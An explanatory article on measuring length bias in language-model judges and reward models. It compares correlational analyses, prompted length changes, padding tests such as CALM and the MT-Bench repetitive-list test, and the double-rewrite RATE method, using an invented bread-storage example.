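# Measuring length bias in language model judges with controlled edits to answers

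## Why length and quality have to be separated by experiment

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate a piece of text, most often another model's answer to a question. Developers use LLM judges to compare models and filter data because human reviewers are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work badly on open-ended writing. Length bias is one suspected fault of these judges. A judge has it if lengthening or shortening an answer changes the verdict when the answer's quality stays the same. The bias can favor either longer or shorter answers, though many papers call it verbosity bias, which describes only a preference for long ones.

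### How a model judges an answer

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define LLM judging as a procedure in which a model receives the material to be judged and a context, usually a prompt template with the criteria, and generates an evaluation. In pointwise judging, the model scores one answer, for example from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Some pairwise prompts allow a tie, and some of these distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones.

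Gu and colleagues quote a scoring prompt in which the judge rates "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details". Under that prompt, a long answer can score higher because it is more detailed, as the prompt's writer intended.

A reward model also evaluates answers, but it is typically a language model modified to output a single score instead of text. Engineers mostly use these scores to train other models. A reward model receives no list of criteria when it scores an answer. Much of the statistical thinking about length comes from work on reward models, but because of these differences, the results do not automatically hold for LLM judges.

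### Length bias as a causal effect

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, state the question for reward models in the language of treatment effects, as a medical trial would. Let X be the question, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be a long and a short version of the same answer, alike in everything except length. R is the score. The average effect of length is then

ATE = E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ],

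the mean difference in score between the two versions. Reber and colleagues note that the definition extends to a function that compares two answers, so it covers pairwise judging too. The difficulty is that a dataset holds only one of the two versions. Somebody has to make the other.

If an extra hundred words bring new and relevant information, an answer's quality changes along with its length. If they are filler, a careful judge may fairly mark the answer down a little, and calling that a bias requires an argument. The direction of the edit can also matter. Reber and colleagues distinguish the effect of removing an attribute from answers that have it from the effect of adding it to answers that lack it, and the two can differ substantially. Padding short answers and shortening long ones may therefore give different results for the same judge, even if both experiments are done correctly.

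The cheap alternative is to take answers as they come and compare the average score of the long ones with the average score of the short ones. Suppose a judge's score depends on length L and on quality Q:

score = a + βL + κQ + noise.

The length bias is β. A researcher who regresses scores on length alone gets, on average, a slope of β + κδ, where δ is how much quality rises per unit of length in that dataset. A judge with no length bias would therefore still show a slope of κδ, which is positive where long answers tend to be better and negative where they tend to be worse.

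In ordinary question answering, δ is probably positive. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which studies judges that also receive images, notes that more informative answers are usually longer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises earlier work which argued that long answers win mainly because they carry more information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) points out that when the longer answer really is more complete, a judge that chooses only by length and a judge that chooses only by quality will pick the same answer. Such pairs therefore cannot distinguish the two judges, however many are used.

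Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a case where the true effect of length should be close to zero. They took a classifier that rates how positive a film review is, treated its output as a reward, and measured how much length raised it. They then resampled the reviews so that long ones were more often positive, keeping the total at 9,374. The difference in average reward between long and short reviews changed sharply with the resampling, although the classifier was the same. They also found that, on several well-known reward models, this simple comparison gave much larger length effects than their causal estimates did. They suggest that the reported length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such correlations in the data. This may or may not hold for LLM judges.

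### Two correlations with opposite signs

Careful authors go beyond comparing averages and adjust for what they can measure. Two analyses from autumn 2026 show how much this helps.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians and then judge the answers. Each judge saw all eight answers to a question without the models' names, scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked the eight from best to worst. The paper mainly examined whether judges favour their own answers, with length as a side analysis. A doubling of answer length was associated with 0.59 more rubric points (95% interval 0.53 to 0.64) and a rank 1.31 places better.

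Ansari and colleagues compared answers within the same question and the same judge, and accounted for which model wrote each answer and for its place in the list. Hard questions, lenient judges, and models that write both well and at length therefore cannot explain the result. But quality can still vary with length among one model's answers. If Claude Opus 5 writes more than usual on one question because it has more relevant information to report, the answer deserves a better mark for completeness, and the gain appears as an effect of length. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may be added detail, unnecessary verbosity, or both. Their analysis did not include an independent measure of quality because physicians had not finished their blinded review of the answers.

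Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, found a relationship between length and score with the opposite sign. They simulated complaints to airlines, hotels, shops and similar businesses. GPT-5 played the customer, and each of seven models, including GPT-5, played the service agent. GPT-5 also judged each finished dialogue from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how well the process ran, and whether the remedy fitted the failure. Ng and colleagues then regressed the scores on the logarithm of the agent's word count, with a separate term for each agent model and each scenario.

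The coefficient was −0.285 for the overall score, −0.554 for the treatment of the customer and only −0.066 for the remedy. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the word count was associated with an overall score about 0.2 points lower.

Here the adjustment removes the effects of each model's habitual style and each complaint's difficulty, but it cannot remove the effect of how an individual conversation unfolds. The word count covers the whole dialogue, which continues until the customer accepts a resolution or gives up. An agent that misses the point has to keep talking, so poor handling makes the dialogue longer. Ng and colleagues conclude that the judge does not equate length with good service. Their data fit that conclusion, but would fit equally well if the judge scored long messages higher and conversations that drag on lower.

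In a second part of the medical study, Ansari and colleagues had the eight models conduct 200 simulated consultations. Every physician model had exactly four turns, so a high word count could not come from a consultation running for more turns. Longer responses again went with better verdicts. At full length, a doubling of the word count went with a rank 2.70 places better. This is suggestive at most, since the task, the criteria and most of the judges differ from those in the complaint study, but it fits the idea that the sign of the association depends on how the length came about. In the terms of the equation above, δ may well be positive for answers to clinical questions and negative for complaint dialogues, and neither regression yields β.

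### Why asking for a longer answer is not enough

If answer length does not vary in a useful way by itself, researchers can prompt models for answers of different lengths. The best-known example is from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model answers 805 fixed instructions and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answers.

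In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) added one of two instructions to the prompt of the model under evaluation, either "Answer with as much detail as possible" or "Be as concise as possible while still providing all the necessary information". One of the models was a GPT-4 preview that also served as the baseline, so its win rate with neither instruction was 50% by construction. The concise prompt lowered that to 22.9%, and the verbose prompt raised it to 64.3%. Claude 2.1 had a win rate of 9.2% with the concise prompt and 24.4% with the verbose one.

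Both the models and the judge are now outdated, but the result still explains why people worried, since a developer could raise a model's leaderboard rank with a one-sentence instruction. The result is much weaker as a measurement of length bias, because a model given such an instruction writes a new answer rather than lengthening or shortening the old one. The new answer may contain different facts, mistakes and reasoning, so some of the swing from 22.9% to 64.3% may reflect fair judgments of different content.

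Asking a model to be brief can change how accurate its answers are. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questions based on satire and misinformation, with a system prompt that was either neutral or asked for brevity. The request for brevity significantly affected 11 of the models, lowering their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. A short answer leaves less room to explain why a question's premise is false.

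Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports the reverse. On 115 benchmark problems, a word limit raised the accuracy of large open models by 26.3 percentage points. He had selected those problems because large models did worse on them than small ones, so almost any change of prompt had room to help, and the size of the gain should not be generalised. Even within this set, the benefit was uneven, and on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, the gap between large and small models widened slightly under the limit. An instruction about length can thus make answers more or less correct, depending on the task, and a judge's scores that reflect this change in correctness are not evidence of length bias.

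Dubois and colleagues controlled for length statistically by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the identity of the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate at equal length.

The correction narrowed the GPT-4 model's range to between 41.9% with the concise prompt and 51.6% with the verbose one. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. That is useful for a leaderboard, but people tend to favour longer answers too, so agreement with them does not prove that the bias is gone.

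The regression still only adjusts observed verdicts, so it has the same problem as the two correlations. The remaining gap between 41.9% and 50% may reflect information that the concise answers lacked or length bias that the regression missed. One of the paper's own tests shows how badly the two can be confused. The test cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the plain regression raised it to 25.9% because it attributed the truncated answers' losses to their shortness. Adding a penalty on the length term reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw value.

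Adjusting for length can even reverse a result. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a check in which a model answered 50 questions from supplied passages under three prompts. One prompt asked for a single short sentence, one was neutral, and one asked for detail with supporting facts. The answers were scored on faithfulness, or how well the passages support their claims. The concise answers beat the verbose ones by 0.179, but removing the part of the score predicted by the logarithm of length put the verbose answers ahead by 0.110. Some adjustment is reasonable, because a short answer makes fewer claims and so gives the judge fewer chances to find an unsupported one. But the prompts differed only in what they asked about length, so prompt and length varied together, and the data offer little evidence of which kind of answer was more faithful.

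### The parts of a controlled experiment

To separate length from quality, an experimenter can take an existing answer and change only its length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gives a complete example, built on CALM, a set of bias tests that other researchers published in 2025. The base answers are to 500 mathematics and science questions with definite solutions. For each question, GPT-4 Turbo had written two answers, both meant to reach the solution, but one was clearer and more coherent.

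In CALM, GPT-4 Turbo then pads the worse answer with text that repeats or elaborates what is there without adding information. The question, the instruction and the competing answer stay the same. This test can reveal a judge that rewards length, but not one that dislikes it, because that judge was already choosing the better answer and would still choose it after the padding. Lukassen and colleagues therefore ran the test a second time with the padding on the better answer.

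The edited answers need to be checked, because a language model told to change one property of a text often changes others. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews to change a single attribute, it also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the reward model scored the corrected text higher. Padding an answer can similarly add a new fact, a clearer explanation or an error. Unless someone checks for these changes, the experiment can confuse the effect of length with the effect of quality, just as the correlations do.

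Another consideration is the judging protocol, which determines whether the judge scores one answer or chooses between two, whether it may declare a tie, the order in which the answers appear, and how the judge is instructed to treat length. Lukassen and colleagues used pairwise judging, showed the better answer first in half of the items, and instructed the judge to ignore length. Any length bias they found therefore persisted despite that instruction.

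The last part is the effect size, the number that sums up how far the edit moved the verdicts. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit. It is not enough by itself, because some judges change their minds when they receive the identical prompt again. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent each unedited prompt twice and recorded the consistency rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition. Their effect size is the excess:

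excess = consistency rate − robustness rate.

If a judge keeps 97% of its verdicts when the comparison is repeated and 90% after padding, the excess is 0.07, meaning the padding changed seven verdicts in a hundred beyond those that change by chance. This can slightly understate the bias of an erratic judge, because a random change sometimes cancels one that the padding caused.

The excess counts changed verdicts whether they went to the longer or the shorter answer. When direction matters and the two answers in a pair are equally good, a signed bias score is more informative. This score is the share of pairs in which the longer answer wins minus the share in which the shorter answer wins. A judge that picks the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, picks the shorter in 25, and declares a tie in 15 scores +0.35. A negative score means that the judge picks the shorter answer more often.

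## Adding redundant text to a fixed answer

Padding leaves the original answer in place, so any effect on the verdict must come from the added text. That text can change more than the answer's length. Using a program to repeat existing sentences adds no new facts, but the result reads unnaturally. Padding written by a language model reads more naturally but is harder to keep free of new content.

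One invented example can show what each edit does. Suppose somebody asks how to stop bread from going stale, and a model gives this answer, which has 40 words without the numerals:

> Bread goes stale because its starch hardens as it cools and ages. Three habits slow this down:
> 1. Keeping the whole loaf in a closed bag
> 2. Storing the bag at room temperature
> 3. Cutting slices only when you need them

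### Copying sentences

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, an open-source set of tests for LLM judges in several languages, pads answers without using a language model at all. The edit, called repeat_pad, appends repeated sentences to the end of the answer. The number of added sentences is

⌈s · (0.5 + s)⌉,

where s is a severity setting and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. KC ran the test at severities of 0.3 and 0.6. The formula gives 0.24 and 0.66, and both round up to 1, so taken literally it adds one sentence at either severity. Since that would make the second setting pointless, the printed formula may lack a factor, perhaps the number of sentences in the answer. With one added sentence, the bread answer might end by repeating "Bread goes stale because its starch hardens as it cools and ages", which brings it to 52 words.

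The judge sees the original and the padded copy together, once in each order, and may choose either or declare a tie. KC counts the original as the correct choice, because the copy contains the same information plus a useless repetition. The effect size, which KC calls verbosity susceptibility, is

v = verdicts for the padded copy / all verdicts on padded pairs.

Ties count in the denominator. A low v can therefore mean that the judge preferred the original or that it saw no difference.

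KC tested one judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model compressed to run on a personal computer. The judge chose the padded copy in 7.5% of verdicts in English, 17.5% in both Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. KC infers that the judge is more susceptible to length in Hindi than in English, but acknowledges that its samples are too small to give stable estimates. It used only ten answers per language, each tested at two severities and in two orders, which makes 40 verdicts per language. The judge therefore chose the padded copy 3 times in English and 10 times in Hindi.

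The overall level is more informative than the ranking of languages. A judge that never declared a tie and had no preference between the two versions would choose the padded one half the time, and this judge chose it much less often than that in all four languages. KC also combines accuracy, consistency and bias into a single reliability score that penalizes verbosity only when v exceeds 0.5. The penalty was therefore zero in every language, and the judge's low reliability score in Swahili came from other faults, mainly verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places.

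Copying keeps the facts and vocabulary unchanged, and the same few lines of code work in any language. But it damages the flow. An answer that ends by repeating its opening sentence looks like a malfunction, and a judge may reject it for that reason even if it favors longer answers that read well. So although preferring the padded copy clearly shows a problem with the judge, rejecting it doesn't rule out a length bias.

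### Restating the items of a list

The best-known padding test is the "repetitive list" attack, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list from MT-Bench, their set of 80 multi-turn questions. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and they inserted the rephrased list before the original. A list of five items became a list of ten in which every point appeared twice. A judge failed if it considered the new answer better than the old one.

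In the bread answer, GPT-4 might write "Seal the entire loaf inside a bag", "Leave that bag at normal room temperature" and "Slice the bread only at the moment you want it". Those 24 words bring the answer to 64.

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). When Zheng and colleagues gave the judges two identical answers, all three always declared a tie, so they did not pick a winner in every comparison.

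These figures cover three judges that newer models have long since replaced, and they do not show how a judge released in 2025 or 2026 would behave. Even in 2023 they did not support a general claim about LLM judges, since one of the three mostly passed. With 23 answers, the test could distinguish a judge that almost always failed from one that rarely did, but it could not measure a moderate bias precisely.

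The 91.3% failure rate may partly reflect the order of the answers as well as their length. In a separate test in the same paper, Claude-v1 picked the first of two similar answers 75% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 50% of the time. If the judges in the list test saw the two versions in only one order, position could explain some of their failures. The identical-answer check does not rule this out, because a judge may call two identical answers a tie but still choose by position when two answers differ slightly.

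Wording may also influence the judges. GPT-4 wrote the inserted list, while the rest of the answer could come from a weaker model, so a judge might prefer the new version because half of its list is better written. GPT-4 failed least as a judge, even though any preference for its own prose would have given it another reason to fail.

The edit also makes the answer appear to contain more advice, since ten numbered items look at a glance like ten pieces of advice. A judge that counts points instead of comparing them would choose the longer list, and the test cannot distinguish this from a preference for more words. The edit can also introduce small contradictions. For example, the padded bread answer has an introduction that mentions three habits, followed by a list of six items, and a strict judge could fairly mark it down for that.

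Neither test yields the signed bias score, because both count ties together with verdicts for the shorter answer. GPT-4's 21 passes could all have been ties, which would suggest that the padding didn't affect its verdicts, or all have been verdicts for the shorter answer, which would suggest a bias against padding.

### Letting a model write all the padding

BabelJudge and the list test both compare an answer with a longer copy of itself. Because the two texts differ only in padding, even a slight preference can decide the verdict. But in practice a judge usually compares answers by different authors, so it matters whether padding can outweigh a real difference in quality.

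In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) built CALM to test judges for length bias and other biases. The length test uses 300 mathematics problems and 200 science questions, each with two answers, and GPT-4 Turbo lengthens the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues later reused this test.

One example in the paper asks for the dot product of two vectors. Both answers correctly give 11, but one sets out the method neatly while the other describes multiplying "top numbers" and "bottom numbers". Only the clumsier answer is padded, and a robust judge should still prefer the neat one.

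The padding prompt tells the model to expand the answer with sentences and phrases that are "relevant to the topic but semantically redundant". It forbids new information, changes of style and anything outside the scope of the original. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reproduces what appears to be the same prompt, which sets no target length and leaves the placement and wording of the added text to the model.

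For the bread answer, the added text could be "In other words, the starch in a loaf becomes firmer with time, and that firmness is staleness" after the first sentence, and "By following these three habits, you can keep bread from going stale so quickly" at the end. The answer would then have 71 words but no new advice.

Ye and colleagues tested six judges. They also repeated each unedited comparison, which makes it possible to calculate the excess:

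| Judge in CALM's length test | Consistency rate | Robustness rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.021 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.999 | 0.952 | 0.047 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.990 | 0.915 | 0.075 |
| GLM-4 | 0.970 | 0.887 | 0.083 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.998 | 0.900 | 0.098 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.994 | 0.884 | 0.110 |

Padding changed between 2 and 11 verdicts in 100, beyond those that changed by chance. All six judges date from 2024 or earlier, so these results too describe older models, but the effect was much smaller than the 91.3% failure rate in the list test might suggest. Both studies tested GPT-3.5, in different versions. It failed on 21 of 23 restated lists but kept 90% of its verdicts when padding was added to the worse answer.

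The difference in quality between the answers probably explains much of this. Across all their tests, Ye and colleagues found stronger biases on pairs drawn from user-preference data than on the mathematics and science pairs. They suggest that the quality gap is more obvious in the mathematics and science pairs, so a bias is less likely to change the judge's choice. A small excess in CALM therefore means that padding rarely reversed a fairly clear preference, but it does not show how padding would affect a close decision.

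CALM also tested the effect of the amount of padding by varying the ratio of the padded length to the original length. Ye and colleagues report that robustness declined as answers grew longer without improving. Some judges became averse to very long answers, while others favoured answers more as they grew. Averaging over the judges could therefore hide these opposite reactions.

CALM's robustness rate mostly misses an aversion to longer answers, because CALM pads only the worse answer. GPT-4o's rate of 0.977 could therefore mean either that it ignores length or that it penalises longer answers.

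CALM's test of emotional tone shows how much results can depend on which answer is edited. GPT-4o kept 98.3% of its verdicts when a model rewrote the worse answer in a sad tone, but only 34.3% when the better answer was rewritten that way. Testing only the worse answer would have suggested that tone barely affects GPT-4o. Padding may not have such a lopsided effect, but the original length test could not detect one, so Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better answer. A judge could plausibly dislike padding, since *Judging the Judges*, which used both expanded and truncated answers, found that the direction of the length preference varied between model families.

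When Ye and colleagues asked two of the judges to look for bias in a judging prompt, GPT-4 Turbo identified the length manipulation in 90% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all of them. A judge that changed its verdict may therefore have recognised the repetition and still preferred the longer explanation, perhaps because it was easier to follow, rather than mistaking repetition for information.

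That last possibility is a weakness of the design. CALM's worse answers are often less clear rather than less correct, and restating a point in other words can make it clearer. The sentence beginning "In other words" in the bread example adds no new fact, but it might help a reader who did not understand the first explanation. The closing sentence also makes the answer look more finished. If the padding makes the worse answer clearer, a judge that switches to it may be responding fairly to an improvement in quality.

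### Padding an answer that is wrong

Better explanations matter less when the padded answer is objectively wrong, because a clearer presentation doesn't make it correct. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* with JudgeBench, which contains 350 pairs of answers to problems in areas such as reasoning, mathematics and coding. JudgeBench's labels are based on correctness rather than human preference.

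Li and colleagues had GPT-4o expand the rejected answer to about 1.5 times its original length and left the correct answer unchanged. The prompt allowed redundant phrasing, examples that restate existing points, and elaboration of existing claims, but no new facts, arguments or conclusions. GPT-4o had also written the original JudgeBench answers, so the padding would not introduce another model's style.

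They chose not to pad pairs from MT-Bench or RewardBench, another benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. The two answers in those pairs can come from different models, and a label based on human preference applies to the texts people read, so it may no longer hold once an experimenter rewrites one of them.

Changing the second item to "Store the bag in the fridge" turns the bread answer into a rejected answer. The answer still has 40 words but is now wrong, because bread goes stale faster in the fridge than at room temperature. GPT-4o might then add "For example, a sandwich loaf can sit on any fridge shelf, because cold air keeps the bread fresh for longer." Those 20 words bring the answer to 60 words, 1.5 times its original length.

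The added sentence more or less follows the prompt, since it elaborates a claim already in the answer. But it also gives the mistake a reason and an example, which could make the mistake more convincing or give the judge a second chance to notice it. Padding a wrong answer this way changes both its length and how well it supports its error. It is also hard for the padding model to elaborate a claim without adding a new one, and "Cold air keeps the bread fresh for longer" arguably adds one.

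The paper's main text describes the padding differently, as irrelevant but non-contradictory content. Irrelevant text would be a harsher edit than redundant text, because a judge can reasonably mark down an answer that goes off topic. The prompt is the better guide to what GPT-4o was told to write.

Li and colleagues ran seven judges on the padded JudgeBench pairs and released the individual verdicts. They published no accuracy figures for these pairs because their tables mostly cover unedited pairs, and they didn't want to include results from pairs they had edited themselves. The size of the effect on JudgeBench is therefore unreported.

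Li and colleagues did publish results for a similar test on their own benchmark, JUDGEREVA-STANDARD, which has 2,092 pairs of answers on medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o added one mistake to one answer in each pair, such as an invented fact, a reversed logical step or a missing qualification. It then expanded the flawed answer to about twice its length, and the researchers regenerated any version that was less than 1.7 or more than 2.3 times as long as the flawed answer. The bread answer with the fridge mistake would grow to about 80 words. Li and colleagues warn against comparing these results directly with any from JudgeBench because the amount of padding differs.

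Their main measure counts a judge as correct only if it picks the sound answer both before and after the padding. They also report the robustness rate, and subtracting it from 100% gives the share of verdicts that changed. The last column below shows that share for a second edit, in which GPT-4o made the text more formal while keeping its length within 20% of the original.

| Judge in the test by Li and colleagues | Correct before and after padding | Changed by padding | Changed by formal rewriting |
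|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.5% | 12.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 12.9% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 15.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.0% | 34.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 33.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.0% | 41.4% | 9.4% |

The paper gives no consistency rate, so the formal rewriting serves as a rough control. Random changes in the verdicts would affect the results of both edits. For GPT-4o, padding changed almost 29 more verdicts per 100 than rewriting did, which chance cannot plausibly explain. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was only one per 100. The control is imperfect because the rewriting seems to have covered both answers, while the padding lengthened only one.

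Other figures in the paper indicate the direction of the changes. With the answers unpadded and in their original order, at least one of the seven judges was wrong on 245 of the 2,092 pairs, so each judge was right on at least 88% of them. GPT-4o was right both before and after padding on only 62%. If the length test used the same order, padding turned a correct verdict into a wrong one on at least 26% of pairs, so most of GPT-4o's changes went towards the longer answer. The same calculation gives at least 24% for Llama-3.3-70B and 37% for GPT-4o-mini.

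GPT-4o wrote the padding and was also one of the judges, so a bias toward its own prose might have contributed. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.3-70B changed its verdicts just as often. Li and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write flawed answers for 200 of the questions, but they did not repeat the length test on those answers, so it is unclear how much the result depends on GPT-4o's way of padding.

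GPT-4o is the only judge that appears in both CALM and this test, although the versions may differ. Padding changed 2.3% of its verdicts in CALM and 33.3% here. Both studies padded the weaker answer, so placement does not explain the difference. Li and colleagues planted deliberately subtle mistakes, which left a smaller quality gap for the padding to overcome, and their padding doubled the length of the answer. They also asked the judge which answer was "more accurate, complete, and reliable" without warning it about length, and a judge could easily take a longer answer to be more complete. Because the studies differ in all these respects at once, it is not possible to tell from them how much each difference contributed.

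## Rewriting the same answer at two lengths

Padded answers often read as if somebody had padded them. A verbose or concise paraphrase avoids this. A language model rewrites the whole answer at another length, with an instruction to keep the content. The result reads like an ordinary answer, and the method can shorten an answer as easily as it lengthens one. A concise paraphrase of the bread answer might be:

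> Bread stales as its starch hardens. Keep the loaf whole in a closed bag at room temperature, and slice only what you need.

The short version has 23 words instead of 40 and gives the same advice, but it turns the numbered list into a sentence and omits the remark that starch hardens as bread cools. A judge that favors lists would give it a lower score, and an experimenter could mistake the lower score for a bias toward longer answers.

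### Why the original is a poor comparison

Comparing the scores of an original answer and its longer or shorter rewrite mixes the effect of length with the effects of any other changes the rewriting model makes, because only one of the two texts has been rewritten. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change only the length of answers, but it also corrected spelling, removed web formatting codes, tidied the layout and made the tone slightly more formal.

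The resulting error has a predictable direction. Let τ be the true effect of length on the score, and suppose that rewriting by itself adds b points on average. Then:

- for an originally short answer, score of the long rewrite − score of the original = τ + b
- for an originally long answer, score of the original − score of the short rewrite = τ − b

If b is positive, a study that only lengthens answers overstates the preference for length, and a study that only shortens them understates it. Using equal numbers of lengthened and shortened answers would cancel the error if b were the same for both groups. But b probably differs between them, because tidying is likely to improve a hastily typed short answer more than a careful long one.

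*One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, shows that such results are hard to interpret. It uses a prompt that asks for a "much more verbose" version of a concise solution to a school mathematics problem, at least two to three times as long. It measures how often each reward model scores a correct solution above an incorrect one. Four of the five models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. The largest drop was from 81.2% to 56.2%, for a model from AllenAI. The fifth, a DeBERTa model, improved from 49.5% to 83.7%.

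The verbose solution differs from the original in more than length, so we can't conclude that four of the models are biased against length and one is biased toward it. A model rewrote the original to produce the verbose solution, so a bias against that model's prose could cause the same drop. The prompt also asks for more explanation and additional context, which changes the content.

Rewrites made for other purposes can also change length. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses GPT-4 rewrites meant to add rich formatting or references to answers, and notes that they can also rephrase or expand the text. Part of an apparent effect of formatting on LLM judges could therefore be due to length.

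### Rewriting the rewrite

Reber and colleagues' remedy is to rewrite a second time. If the original answer is short, GPT-4o lengthens it and then shortens the result. If the original is long, GPT-4o shortens it and then lengthens the result. The experimenter discards the original and compares the two rewrites, which should share GPT-4o's spelling, layout and tone. The researchers call the method RATE, for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators.

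One example is a short question about comparing "an Orc IRL to WoW". In the long version, GPT-4o expanded the slang to "in real life" and "World of Warcraft". When it then shortened the long version, it did not restore the slang. The second rewrite therefore differs from the long version mainly in length, whereas the original also differs in slang.

Let x be the question, y the original answer and R the score. Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of y that makes it long, and Re(y, 0) is a rewrite that makes it short. The estimated effect of length for one answer is:

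originally long: R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

originally short: R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Both lines subtract the score of a short text from the score of a long one, so a positive number means that the longer text scored higher. The average of the first line over all n₁ originally long answers estimates the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), where the "treated" answers are the ones that were long to begin with. The average of the second line over all n₀ originally short answers estimates the effect on the untreated (ATU). The overall estimate weights the two by their numbers:

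ATE = (n₁ · ATT + n₀ · ATU) / (n₁ + n₀).

An invented example shows what the second rewrite does. Suppose a reward model's score doesn't depend on length but drops by about a point for careless spelling. Answers A and B are short and full of typos, while C and D are long and free of typos.

| Answer | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect using the original | Effect using two rewrites |
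|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 5.0 | 6.2 | 6.0 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| B (short) | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| C (long) | 7.0 | 6.9 | 7.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| D (long) | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average | | | | +0.6 | +0.05 |

The long originals average 6.5 and the short ones 4.5, an apparent length effect of 2.0 points. Reber and colleagues call only this estimate "naive". Comparing each original with its first rewrite reduces the estimate to 0.6, all of it due to the corrected spelling in A and B. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.05, which is close to the true effect.

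Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues only about $60. The procedure does need some supervision. GPT-4o sometimes answered a text phrased as a question instead of rewriting it, so they had to add an instruction against this.

### Why the rewriting error cancels

The argument for the method divides an answer's properties into W, Z and ξ. W is its length, either 1 for long or 0 for short. Z is everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic and the language. The Greek letter ξ (xi) covers everything that rewriting may change by accident, such as spelling and sentence structure. Reber and colleagues then make two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum,

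R = R_WZ(x, W, Z) + R_ξ(x, ξ),

so that a tidy layout, for instance, is worth the same in a long answer as in a short one. The other is that every rewrite draws its accidental properties at random from the same distribution, whichever way the length changes.

For an originally long answer, let ξ₁ be the accidental properties after the first rewrite and ξ₂ those after the second. The estimated effect is

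[R_WZ(x, 1, Z) + R_ξ(x, ξ₂)] − [R_WZ(x, 0, Z) + R_ξ(x, ξ₁)].

Because ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, R_ξ has the same expected value in both brackets and cancels, leaving R_WZ(x, 1, Z) − R_WZ(x, 0, Z), the effect of length alone. The same steps work for an originally short answer. A single pair can still contain an error, which only averaging over many pairs removes. If the original replaces the second rewrite, its properties come from a human author instead of GPT-4o and may not have the same average value.

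The effects of the accidental properties cancel as long as they change the score by the same amount, on average, in both rewrites. GPT-4o therefore doesn't have to correct every mistake. In one of the printed examples, it left almost all the misspellings after the first sentence uncorrected in both rewrites, so they affect the two scores about equally.

### Tests against known effects

Reber and colleagues first tested the method on a property that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did and left the others clean. FsfairX, the reward model in this test, gives lower scores to text with typos, but the true effect of starting with a vowel should be near zero.

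One misspelled review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting that version to start with a vowel left the score unchanged. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites suggests no effect. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more biased as typos became more frequent, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

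The length test used the classifier that rates how positive a film review is. The naive estimate changed with the make-up of the sample. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative as more of the long reviews in the sample were positive, while the double-rewrite estimate did not. The second rewrite helped, but most of the improvement over the naive estimate came from the first.

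They also measured the effect of helpfulness on the scores of ArmoRM, another reward model, using 5,148 answers from a dataset with human ratings. When they increased the share of helpful answers that were complex, the naive estimate grew while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant. The true effect is unknown, so this test shows that the method is stable but not that its estimates are accurate.

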